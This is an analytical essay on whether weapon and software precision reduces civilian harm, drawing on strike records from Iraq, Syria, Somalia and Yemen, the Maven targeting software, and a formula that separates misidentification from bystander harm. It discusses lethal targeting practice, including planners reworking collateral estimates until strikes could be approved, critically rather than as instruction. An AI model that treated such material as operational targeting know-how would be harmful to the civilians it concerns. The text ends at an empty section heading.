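# Does machine precision reduce harm in deployment? The evidence from bombs, drones, policing, medicine and driverless cars

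## What precision measures and what counts as harm

The precision claim is the argument that a machine picks or hits its intended target more exactly than the alternative and therefore does less harm. People have made this argument about guided bombs, armed drones, software that proposes military targets, crime-forecasting programs, tools that read medical scans, and driverless cars. Engineers can test a machine's precision before deployment, but harm depends on how people then use it and has to be counted in the field.

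Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, the company behind the US military's Maven targeting software, recently made a claim about precision that doesn't mention civilians. *Palantir CEO* (Phillips, 2026) quotes him as saying that America can now "target more precisely, more accurately, more quickly". Some months later, a Palantir spokesperson told journalists that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports the argument that connects the two remarks, with supporters saying that the software tells targets apart better and so spares bystanders.

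The claim that precision reduces harm is older than AI. In *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, Andresen (2025) describes the paradox that military officials routinely call recent wars, such as the one against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the most precise in history, yet thousands of civilians keep dying in them. Andresen blames the law of war, which was not designed for heavy reliance on air power or for fighters who live among civilians. But part of the paradox may be verbal, since the officials and their critics can both be right if they are talking about different quantities.

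### Meanings of precision

Weapons engineers quote a weapon's circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half of a missile's projectiles should fall (Department of Defense, *circular error probable*). The other half land farther out, and the figure sets no limit on how far. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) puts the radius at roughly 3,300 feet for a B-17 bomber in the Second World War. At that level of error, an air force needed about 9,000 bombs from 1,500 aircraft to be fairly sure of destroying one small target. For the JDAM, a $22,000 tail kit that steers an unguided bomb to a set of coordinates, the radius is under 20 feet from as far as fifteen miles away.

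That enormous gain concerns only where the bomb lands, not what the explosion does next. A writer who had watched British drone crews at work reports in The Conversation that the 2,000-pound version has a landing error of between 10 and 30 metres but can kill people several hundred metres away. The writer uses "precision" for the size and predictability of the blast, and "accuracy" for closeness to the aim point.

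Statisticians use the word for anything that sorts cases, such as a scan reader or a program that picks trucks out of video. Precision in their sense is the share of flagged cases that are right. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing in question is among all the cases examined. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Run it on 10,000 people of whom 5,000 have a disease, and about 95% of its flags are right. Run it on 10,000 people of whom only 100 have the disease, and it raises 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so that about 15% are right. Nothing about the detector has changed. (Medical alerts have to live with exactly this arithmetic.)

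Markham and Schmitt insist that precision includes choosing the right target. Their definition covers locating and identifying the target, striking it accurately and in time, and checking the result. Their example is a pair of American attacks on Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan, where the missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them but the process that chose the buildings had failed. This broad definition is sensible for lawyers, but if a strike only counts as precise when it hits the right target, the claim that "precise strikes spare civilians" is close to true by definition. The figures that people cite to support the claim mostly measure landing errors.

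### Wrong targets and bystanders

Misidentification means treating a civilian person or place as a military target. Collateral damage means harm to bystanders or civilian property from an attack on a correctly identified target. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, Lewis's report for the US Joint Staff, lists civilian facilities and equipment alongside casualties.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents analysed by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military. In Afghanistan, American officers assumed that when civilians died, they died near a valid target. The precautions based on this assumption failed, and incidents kept rising between 2006 and 2008. CNA found that in about half the cases, the military had mistaken civilians for the enemy and attacked them. Lewis and Ilachinski write that a guided munition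 "has no value in mitigating civilian harm" when this happens.

Soldiers may misidentify people by misreading their behaviour, as when a driver doesn't slow down at a checkpoint because heavy dust hid the signal. They may also start by tracking a real combatant and switch to a civilian vehicle without noticing. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone crew fired a Hellfire, one of the most accurate missiles in service, at a family's Toyota that the military had mistaken for an Islamic State target's car. The strike killed ten civilians.

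Poor aim is only one of several causes of collateral damage. Most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski describe involved people the attackers did not expect, such as families inside a building or someone who walked into view after the military had made its estimate. Better aim does not protect a family that nobody knew was in the house, unless it also lets the crew use a smaller bomb.

Object-recognition software adds a further complication, because detecting an object is easier than identifying it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, says the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died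 and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike was still based on a misidentification.

### The arithmetic of total harm

A short formula keeps these quantities apart:

H = N × (m × a + (1 − m) × b)

Here H is total harm, N is the number of uses, m is the share of uses that go to a wrong target, a is the average harm when the target is wrong, and b is the average harm to bystanders when the target is right. The expression inside the outer brackets is the harm per use.

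If 10 of 100 strikes hit the wrong target and kill four people each on average, while the other 90 kill one bystander each, the total is 130 deaths. Suppose better guidance then cuts bystander deaths to 0.2 per correct strike, but commanders strike three times as often. If the share of wrong targets and the deaths per wrong strike stay the same, the total rises to 174.

| Situation | N | m | a | b | Harm per use | Total harm |
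|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 1.30 | 130 |
| Better guidance | 100 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 58 |
| Better guidance, three times the use | 300 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 174 |

Better guidance lowers b but doesn't change N or m. The 40 deaths from wrong targets therefore remain in the second row, where they make up over two-thirds of the total, up from under a third. Even perfect guidance, with b at zero, could not prevent them. A more accurate weapon might raise a, since a crude bomb aimed at the wrong house has some chance of missing it. The entire reduction in deaths disappears once the number of strikes passes about 224.

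There are reasons to expect use to grow when weapons or software improve, though the formula cannot establish that it does. Karp's boast included the words "more quickly". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that makes operators check for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target, which ought to lower b and perhaps m. The article also suggests that such assurances could cut delays. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, recalls planners in 2015 who said that approval for a single target could take more than 45 days because the rules demanded certainty of no collateral damage. A tool that makes each strike safer and removes the delay tends to lower harm per use and raise N.

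Defenders of the precision claim can fairly reply that the 200 extra strikes may have replaced artillery fire or a ground assault that would have killed more people. The formula counts the harm a system does but not the harm it prevents, and preventing harm is most of the purpose of a medical alert or a driverless car. Any verdict therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Lewis and Ilachinski give an example of what goes wrong without that comparison. Forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. The shots had also been one of the only ways to warn people off, and civilian harm rose overall without them.

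The formula also treats m, a and b as fixed while N grows, which may understate the harm. A commander with spare capacity may work down the list to targets backed by weaker intelligence, and m would then rise with N.

### Harm that is hard to count

Death is the easiest harm to count, but even deaths are not always reported. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 and then carried out at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Outside pressure sometimes gets deaths acknowledged. The Department of Defense accepted that it had killed more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars, which records civilian harm strike by strike, had already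 documented the campaign.

Other harms are rarely counted. Fear goes unrecorded unless someone interviews the people who live under drones or on patrolled streets. A family that flees a district may appear in refugee statistics without being linked to a particular strike. If police stop a person because software flagged them, find nothing and move on, the stop can look like routine work. Lewis and Ilachinski note that militaries often fail to consider how a strike will affect electricity and water supplies, where the effects on civilians can be widespread and lasting. Several of these harms probably depend more on how often a system is used than on how accurate each use is, so uncounted harm could rise with heavier use even as deaths per use fall.

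### What each kind of evidence can show

A benchmark is a fixed test with known answers that gives different systems comparable scores. It can show how often a system is right under the conditions of the test, which at best helps to estimate m. In 2024 Maven reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Newer models presumably do better, but a better score in clear weather still would not show how well they do in snow. Benchmark scores and the circular error probable are both proxies for harm, meaning that they are easy to measure and stand in for the quantity that matters. A proxy can be useful if somebody checks it against that quantity, but Lewis and Ilachinski report that nobody calibrates the military's models for estimating collateral damage against the results of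 actual strikes.

A field count tallies harm in real use. The simplest field count is a total, which reflects the number of uses (N) along with every other factor, so analysts often use a rate instead. In Afghanistan, CNA monitored the share of strikes that harmed civilians. This differs from harm per use, because a strike that kills one civilian counts the same as a strike that kills thirty. A field count includes no comparison case, and it depends on who is counting and what they can see.

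The closest thing to a before-and-after test of Maven comes from Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article gives figures from Airwars, which documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before. In the two years after, it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and greater harm per strike accounts for about 19.

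The comparison cannot show whether Maven caused any of this. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The government then loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and officers further down the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*, the version of the article on Airwars' site, that the number of American strikes that drew on Maven's algorithms remains classified. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than the headline about rising deaths suggests. Palantir, which says its technology protects civilians, would need the same missing records to show that it does.

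Before-and-after comparisons are more persuasive when the change is specific and the rate of harm changes along with the total. In Afghanistan, commanders rewrote their rules on air strikes and checkpoints after CNA's 2009 analysis. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and kept falling, and harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it. CNA was judging the effect of its own advice, and Lewis and Ilachinski themselves warn that such rates depend on terrain, enemy tactics and the type of operation. Still, the drop followed changes in how people used force, and no new weapon explains it.

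A randomised trial assigns a system by chance, which gives researchers the comparison group that a field count lacks. If the trial is large enough, chance also evens out the rule changes and shifting conditions that complicate the figures from Somalia, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the system. Hospitals and police forces can run such trials, but an air force at war can hardly choose at random which suspected fighters to bomb. A trial measures only the average effect on the outcomes that researchers chose to record, at the scale they tested. If they recorded arrests but not wrongful stops, they can't learn from the trial how the system affected wrongful stops, and a result from a hundred uses may not hold when an agency triples them.

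## Guided bombs in the war against Islamic State

Islamic State, the jihadist group that overran much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, lost its cities to local ground troops backed by an American-led air coalition. Barack Obama called the bombing "the most precise air campaign in history". In 2017 a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, made almost the same claim. That September the coalition's former top commander, Stephen Townsend, published an article under a headline that called reports of civilian deaths "vastly inflated". *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) later compared Obama's claim with the Pentagon's confidential files.

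The officials were probably right about where the bombs landed. According to a common American planning comparison, an air force in the Vietnam War needed about 176 unguided bombs from 30 aircraft to be fairly sure of destroying one small target. By the 1991 Gulf War, a single aircraft could do it with one or two laser-guided bombs. Nearly all of those 176 bombs would have missed, and in a city they would have hit other people's homes. Khan, who has probably done more than anyone to document the coalition's mistakes, accepts that American bombs hit their targets with "near-unerring accuracy".

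Officials also claimed, based on the coalition's own data, that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. For *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) went to northern Iraq to check that figure.

### A survey on the ground

Human rights groups had mostly investigated a handful of strikes at a time, usually ones already known to have gone wrong, so their findings could not show how often strikes went wrong. Khan and Gopal wanted a sample that included the strikes that had gone well. They chose three areas of Nineveh province that Islamic State had held and visited all 103 sites that aircraft had hit there while the group was in control. The areas were the centre of Shura, a small town; the centre of Qaiyara, a larger one; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul.

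At each site they interviewed witnesses and dug through the rubble for bomb fragments and for signs of Islamic State, such as weapons, literature or the remains of fighters. They compared satellite images from before and after, and left out buildings that ground fighting or revenge demolitions had destroyed. They mapped the houses where members of the group had lived. Local administrators, security forces or health officials then had to confirm each reported death.

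The Iraqi Air Force had also bombed these places, so Khan and Gopal had to work out whose aircraft had hit each site. They sent the coordinates to the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, where analysts compared them with the coalition's log. The analysts called a site a probable coalition strike if the log had an entry within 50 metres, and an unlikely one otherwise. Thirty sites were rated probable. Khan and Gopal also did the calculation with a looser limit of 600 metres, and Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the pair, gives the deaths for the whole sample.

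| Sites included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 | 0.70 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 | 0.83 |
| All sites | 103 | about one in five | 75 | 0.73 |

Khan and Gopal found that about one in five strikes killed civilians, 31 times the coalition's rate of one in 157. If the coalition's rate had held in these towns, a sample of 103 strikes would most likely have included one such strike or none, but they found about twenty. The coalition had acknowledged 466 civilian deaths in Iraq, roughly 0.03 per strike, compared with about 0.7 in the survey.

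A strict limit on the matching distance excludes coalition strikes that were logged in the wrong place, and a loose one includes Iraqi strikes. The coalition's log was certainly wrong in places. Coalition analysts doubted that the coalition had hit Qaiyara's water plant, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away, yet the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. The same thing happened with the town's main bridge. The table shows that the rate hardly changes with the matching distance, but the number of deaths that can be attributed to the coalition ranges from 21 to 54. "One in five" is therefore a more robust finding than any death toll.

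The sample is also small, with six deadly strikes out of 30. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of deadly strikes runs from about one in ten to more than one in three, though this is only a rough guide because the sample was not random. The bottom of that range is still about 15 times the coalition's figure.

The choice of areas is a more serious limit. The 14,000 strikes across Iraq presumably included many on open country with few civilians, whereas all 103 sites were in built-up places. The figure of 31 therefore compares three towns with a whole country and probably overstates the gap. In central Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, compared with roughly one in eight in Shura and Aden together. Most civilians had left Shura before the heaviest bombing.

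Other features of the sample would instead make it understate civilian deaths. It excludes western Mosul, where the worst of the killing may have happened, and everything after a rule change in December 2016 that let more ground commanders call in strikes. Gopal told Airwars that the coalition had better informants in Nineveh than in Anbar province because of an old alliance with a local tribe. The families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so the survey missed their dead children.

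None of this makes the official number credible, because the two counts also disagree where they cover the same area. The coalition had acknowledged one civilian death in or near Qaiyara, and the Iraqi Air Force none. Khan and Gopal documented 43 in the centre of the town alone. The coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths in the full sample, including the 21 at sites that its own analysts had matched.

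According to the interview, Khan had expected the Iraqi Air Force to have a far worse record than the coalition, but the rate among probable coalition strikes was about the same as in the whole sample. This is weak evidence against the precision claim, since the 73 unmatched sites mix Iraqi strikes with badly logged coalition ones.

### How the coalition counted

Most of the deaths that the coalition acknowledged came to light when one of its own pilots or analysts noticed a civilian on the video. Officers used a checklist to assess outside reports, many of them from Airwars. They looked for a matching strike in the log, and if they found one, they could review the footage. They classed a report as credible if they thought the strike had more likely than not hurt civilians. Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. Only 216 of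 those 1,311 ended in a finding of "credible".

Most reports never reached video review. Hathaway and Khan (2024) calculate in *“Mistakes” in War* that officers rejected more than half of the dismissed claims because they could find no strike in the log for that area. They rejected about a quarter for lack of detail, such as an exact location or a date. Yet one assessment officer wrote that the log was "not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". The military's own records placed one strike 11 kilometres north of Raqqa, but the coordinates it gave Airwars were for an empty field more than 100 kilometres away.

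Strike footage was also poor evidence of civilian deaths. Crews filmed after a strike to learn whether the bomb had destroyed its target, often for only seconds or minutes. That was too short to show neighbours pulling people out of a collapsed house, especially since rescuers often waited in case a second bomb followed. After a strike on a Mosul neighbourhood in January 2017, officers reviewed one minute and 22 seconds of video, saw no civilian casualties and rejected the claim that there had been any. The strike had killed 16 civilians, which the Pentagon acknowledged in September 2020 after years of follow-up by Khan's newspaper. Across all 1,311 files, investigators visited a site once and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases.

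Some of this may have been bad faith. An analyst who captured strike imagery told Khan that superiors would have the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. But the count would be low even if every officer were honest. A commander approves a strike because the camera shows no civilians, and afterwards an officer treats footage from the same kind of camera, pointed at the same roof, as evidence that no civilians died. Anyone hidden before the strike is likely to be missed in the count too, so the strikes that most need checking look the least harmful.

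### What went wrong in the Pentagon's own cases

The forms had no box for causes, so Khan had to piece them together from the files. Khan's team also visited the sites of 60 cases that the military had found credible and about three dozen others. Hathaway and Khan later reviewed the credible cases again with a team of research assistants.

| Cause | Share of the Pentagon's cases | Share of casualties the Pentagon acknowledged | Share of cases at sites visited | Share of casualties at sites visited |
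|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | not given | 17% | nearly a third |
| Civilians present but undetected | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three-quarters |
| Secondary explosions | not given | nearly a third | not given | half |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | over half | 10% | not given | not given |

The rows overlap, since a strike can go wrong in several ways at once. The sites visited are not a random sample. Survivors of a bombed apartment block are presumably easier to find than the relatives of one man hit on a road, so those columns probably overrepresent big incidents. The table also covers only reported strikes, so it can show why strikes went wrong but not how often.

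Even so, the difference between the columns is informative. The most common cause in the Pentagon's cases is a person walking into the picture while the weapon is in flight. A camera over the target records such deaths, but this cause accounts for only a tenth of the casualties. Overhead video tends to miss the causes that killed most people at the sites Khan visited.

Misidentification is the clearest example. Lawrence Lewis, who had studied the same problem in Afghanistan for CNA, warned in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study that military reports would undercount it because so few troops were on the ground. The earlier survey supports his warning. In about half of the deadly strikes that Khan and Gopal examined, they could find no Islamic State target nearby. In about a third, civilians had died near a real one. Since one in five strikes was deadly, the share of strikes on a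 wrong target in these three areas, m in the formula for total harm, was probably around a tenth. It would be higher if other misdirected bombs killed nobody, and lower if some targets had moved away without leaving a trace.

#### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that fit existing beliefs. Khan found it repeatedly in the files. Analysts mistook rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters, and men on motorcycles for an attack in formation.

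The bombing of the Razzo family's houses shows how a carefully planned strike can hit the wrong target. In September 2015 the coalition destroyed two neighbouring houses in Mosul with direct hits, killing four members of the family, and posted the video online as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. According to records that Khan and Gopal obtained, the coalition had intelligence that the houses were an Islamic State command centre. The source had apparently confused them with an abandoned compound next door. A drone crew then filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. Analysts saw men open a gate for visitors and took this for controlled access to a headquarters. They saw no weapons, but noted that the group did not show its weapons openly. They saw no women or children outdoors, in a city where women rarely went out and at an hour when almost everybody stayed in from the heat.

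The error is easy to state in terms of probability. New evidence should change a belief only as far as it is more likely under one explanation than under the other:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing this at a headquarters ÷ chance of seeing it at a family home)

If the tip alone made an analyst 70 percent sure that the building was a headquarters, seeing men open a gate should not have changed that, because men open gates at family homes too. If the chance of seeing no women outdoors was 95 percent at a headquarters and 80 percent at a family home under Islamic State, seeing none should have made the analyst about 73 percent sure. These figures are invented, but with any reasonable ones the 95 minutes of video added almost nothing to an outdated tip. The analysts counted the video as confirmation. Longer filming would have helped only if somebody had been looking for things that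 a headquarters would not have. The military's own review conceded that more video might have revealed women and domestic activity.

Errors of this kind can also build on each other. In November 2016 a special operations unit looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and judged that they held ammonium nitrate. The unit bombed a truck that had left the compound and saw what looked like a further explosion. This seemed to confirm the presence of explosives, and the unit got approval to hit three buildings. Reviewers later concluded that the flash was the blast reflecting off a nearby building, and that the supposed factory was more likely a cotton gin. They accepted two civilian deaths, compared with nine in online reports. Investigators found similar misreadings of ordinary behaviour behind the Kabul strike of 2021.

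#### People the cameras missed

Failure to detect civilians contributed to nearly three-quarters of the casualties at the sites Khan visited. Analysts sometimes judged an area free of civilians after an 11-second scan. They assumed that people would leave their homes when they heard aircraft, but neighbours tended to gather in one house for safety. In July 2016 about 200 villagers from Tokhar, in northern Syria, were spending their nights in four houses on the edge of the hamlet, as far from the fighting as they could get. American special forces mistook the houses for staging areas, bombed them and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan documented the deaths of more than 120 villagers. The military's investigators acknowledged that between seven and 24 civilians might have been among the fighters.

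Some strikes went ahead even though information about the risk to civilians was available. Before a strike on a suspected chemical weapons site in western Mosul in March 2016, analysts saw ten children playing near the target. They classed the children as passers-by and moved the attack to night-time. Hathaway and Khan report that one person in the approval meeting objected that the children probably lived there, given where local families let children play. The strike killed 21 civilians, by the newspaper's count.

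#### Secondary explosions and the collateral estimate

Before a planned strike, specialists use a computer to estimate how many civilians it will kill. The estimate depends on the weapon, the type of building and how many people are likely to be nearby. It often failed to predict what happens when a bomb sets off explosives stored at the target. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, in a strike that Americans had planned. The estimate was zero civilian deaths, the most the Dutch would accept. The blast sent a visible shock wave more than 750 feet from the target. As many as 70 people died, most of them displaced families who were squatting in the district.

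The most damaging testimony in the files is about how planners reached that zero. The air force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours reworking the strike to make the estimate acceptable, and that this was standard practice in the campaign. When the estimate was too high, commanders asked for weapons with a smaller blast. Another specialist said that commanders typically wanted both a completely destroyed building and a low estimate. The collateral estimate is a proxy for bystander deaths, but planners here adjusted the strike until the estimate was acceptable, and a wide choice of accurate weapons made that easier.

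Relabelling the target could have the same effect. In early 2017, just before a strike on a house that planners believed was an Islamic State sleeping place, someone spotted three children on the roof. The next day's paperwork included the children but described the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could be struck without approval from higher up. Hathaway and Khan report that the strike killed twelve civilians and left the group's real sleeping quarters, across the street, untouched.

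Lewis told Khan that this happens because the military develops more precise weapons and then uses them to make "attacks that maybe we couldn't do before" instead of lowering the risk to civilians. If so, improvements in b, the harm to bystanders per correct strike, allow growth in N, the number of strikes. This is one insider's judgement, and the files cannot prove it because they don't record which strikes commanders would have rejected with less precise bombs.

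There is better evidence that rules mattered independently of weapons. Gopal told Airwars that civilian deaths in eastern Mosul rose visibly within about 15 days of the December 2016 rule change that let commanders closer to the front approve strikes. The battle for western Mosul had not yet begun, and the coalition was presumably still dropping the same bombs. Gopal was describing field observations, not a published count, and the pace of bombing may have changed too. But his account is consistent with Somalia and Afghanistan, where harm also changed after the rules did.

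### Raqqa

Raqqa, in Syria, was Islamic State's de facto capital. The Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia, surrounded it in May 2017 and took it that October with the help of American aircraft and artillery. The Pentagon later asked RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, how the campaign had affected civilians. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people and read thousands of pages of records, according to Irving's *Civilian Casualties*, an article about the study.

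The fighting in Raqqa damaged or destroyed an estimated 11,000 buildings. RAND estimated that it left 60 to 80 percent of the city uninhabitable, as reported in CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*. Raqqa had the highest density of structural damage of any city in Syria, including Aleppo.

RAND traced much of the harm to decisions that commanders made before any particular bomb fell. They encircled the city because the aim was now to annihilate the remaining fighters instead of driving them out. This also trapped the civilians, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). Commanders also relied on air power with very few Americans on the ground, so planners lacked information about where people were sheltering. Most strikes were "dynamic", meaning that fighters on the spot called them in and planners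 had minutes to look for civilians. The militia was losing people it could not easily replace, and often preferred bringing down a whole building to searching it for one sniper.

A more accurate bomb changes none of these things. Encirclement puts more people near every target, which raises b for every later strike, however well the crew aims.

RAND also criticised the coalition's risk assessments, in which officers thought hard about casualties from each strike but "largely ignored" the long-term effect on people's livelihoods, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). Assessing strikes one at a time can also hide the total number of deaths. Suppose a rule permits any strike with an expected toll below half a death. A hundred permitted strikes could be expected to kill up to 50 people, and a thousand up to 500. The legal test of proportionality weighs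 expected civilian harm against expected military gain. In this campaign officers applied it to each attack separately, and nobody had the job of adding up the results. RAND recommended that the Pentagon consider how its strategic choices affect the risk to civilians, CNN (2022) reported.

Estimates of civilian deaths differ by a factor of about nine. The Pentagon accepts that its strikes and shelling more likely than not killed 178 civilians. Outside organisations, including Amnesty International and Airwars, have identified 744 people whose deaths they attribute to American attacks, and have reports of hundreds more. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) puts the likely toll of coalition action at 1,600 or more. CBS News, summarising RAND, gives the same figure as a maximum, with "as many as 1,600" civilian casualties.

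The lowest figure is the easiest to explain. RAND found that although the official standard was "more likely than not", officials in practice wanted a "smoking gun" before they would investigate. They would look at images of the wreckage, see no bodies and close the case. After they dismissed one case, a night strike on a former school before the battle, Human Rights Watch workers visited the site and collected the names of 40 dead. The figure of 744 relies on families and local witnesses, who may not always know whose shell hit a house. That total also includes deaths from artillery, which fired so intensively that crews burned out the barrels of two howitzers, so Raqqa is not a pure test of guided bombs. The true toll of American fire is very unlikely to be as low as 178, but it is hard to say how far it exceeds 744.

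RAND stressed that it was not accusing the coalition of breaking the law of war. Amnesty International argues that the coalition did break it, by launching strikes likely to cause excessive harm and failing to distinguish military targets from civilians. If the coalition did act lawfully, then a force with accurate weapons, a sincere policy of protecting civilians and lawful procedures can still wreck most of a city.

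RAND's lead author, Michael McNerney, said that the Syrian government and its Russian and Iranian partners undoubtedly did far more harm to civilians in Syria overall, Baldor reported for the Associated Press. That is a fair point about totals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of precision, since those forces also had different aims and sometimes attacked civilians deliberately. Airwars' *Death in the city* (2018) found that civilian harm in urban battles tracks how intensively a force uses explosive weapons, with similar outcomes in American-led and Russian campaigns. PAX and Airwars conclude that precision is not a key determinant of harm in cities. This correlation can't rule out that guidance helps somewhat, because the fiercest battles draw both the most bombs and the most killing on the ground. But it suggests that any benefit from guidance is small compared with the effect of the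 number of bombs.

A more relevant comparison for Raqqa may be the same operation with more soldiers, since RAND noted that limits on American troop numbers had made targeting information worse. But more soldiers would then have died, and avoiding those deaths was a large part of the appeal of fighting from the air.

### The precision paradox and the uncounted successes

Amos Fox, a former US Army officer who writes about land warfare, uses the term "precision paradox" for one way that accurate bombs can ruin a city. A guided bomb lands where the crew aims it, but the fighter in the building survives or has already moved next door. The crew then needs another bomb for the next building, and perhaps several more after that, so strikes that each count as precise can together destroy a street.

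If a strike succeeds with probability p, and the fighters move on after each failure, a force needs 1/p strikes on average for each success. If each strike kills b bystanders on average, the force kills b/p bystanders per success. In the earlier example, better guidance cuts bystander deaths from 1 to 0.2 per strike. If only one guided strike in five succeeds, the force still kills one bystander per success, the same as with a crude bomb that works the first time.

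Events in Mosul and Raqqa fit this description. In Raqqa, Islamic State fighters had tunnelled between buildings and kept falling back to new positions, often in crowded areas. In Mosul in January 2017, an aircrew attacked a building that they believed held four fighters. The weapon malfunctioned and only part of the building fell. Video showed eight people in the ruins, some of them apparently children, but the strike team reported no civilians and hit the building again. Three families had been sheltering there. A survivor, Qusay Saad, said he had pulled his baby daughter from the rubble and turned to free his son when the second bomb hit. It killed his wife, the baby and another son.

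Fox's paradox depends on comparing guided bombs with unguided ones that work the first time, but the figures from Vietnam show that unguided bombs rarely did. If guided strikes often need repeating, unguided ones would need repeating far more. The paradox is a persuasive argument against the belief that accuracy makes city fighting clean, but a weak one against guidance itself, unless commanders choose to fight for a city from the air because they have guided bombs.

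Military lawyers who defend guided weapons argue instead that successes go uncounted, because investigators go to the places where people have died. When a bomb destroys a room full of fighters and leaves the family next door alive, nobody files a report. This is a good objection to estimating rates of civilian harm from the Pentagon files, which consist entirely of allegations, and it applies to Raqqa as well. Human Rights Watch, which collected the names of 145 civilians from a local activist around the Syrian town of Tabqa, also heard from residents that many strikes there had hit Islamic State with relatively little civilian harm.

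The objection doesn't apply to Khan and Gopal, who visited every bombed site in their three areas so that they would also count the strikes that killed no civilians. They found no civilian deaths from about four strikes in five. That is far better than the indiscriminate bombing of earlier wars would suggest, but far worse than the 156 in 157 implied by the coalition's own count.

The lawyers could make a stronger case by comparing the bombing with its alternatives. Khan watched Shia militias try and fail to retake the Iraqi town of Bashir, from which Islamic State had fired mortars with chemical agents at a neighbouring town. Kurdish forces with coalition air support then took it within hours, perhaps with a fraction of the troops. Much of Bashir was in ruins the next day, but a long siege or leaving Islamic State in place might have been worse. In central Qaiyara, Islamic State executed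 18 civilians during the two years in which air strikes killed 43. Nobody has measured how much harm a slower ground war would have done. The comparison might well favour the bombing, but that would be an argument for air support and only partly for precision.

### Yemen

The claim that precision reduces harm depends on attackers trying to avoid civilians, as the coalition's planners in Iraq and Syria were by most accounts doing. In Yemen, where a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing the Houthi movement in 2015, the German conflict researchers Marius Bales and Max Mutschler argue that guided weapons made it easy to hit civilian sites on purpose.

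This follows from the gain in accuracy since Vietnam. If destroying one small building takes 176 bombs and 30 aircraft, an air force will hesitate to use them on a food warehouse or a clinic. If it takes one aircraft and one bomb, a government that wants to make life unbearable in enemy territory can destroy such places one by one, at little risk to its pilots. Guidance makes any target easier to hit, whatever the reason for choosing it. When a government chooses targets this way, better accuracy means more civilian deaths per bomb.

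Intent is difficult to prove. American-made guided bombs killed about 140 people at a funeral in Sanaa in October 2016 and dozens of children on a school bus in Dahyan in August 2018. The Saudi-led coalition blamed faulty information for the funeral strike and eventually admitted mistakes over the bus. Accurate weapons rule out the excuse that the bomb went astray, but not misidentification. The Razzo case shows that planners can hit exactly the family home they aimed at because they honestly believe it is a headquarters. A single direct hit on a civilian building therefore cannot distinguish malice from confirmation bias. Repeated strikes on the same kinds of site can do so if they continue after the attackers have learned what the sites are, so Bales and Mutschler's argument depends on the whole run of targets and not on the worst individual strikes.

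## American drone strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan

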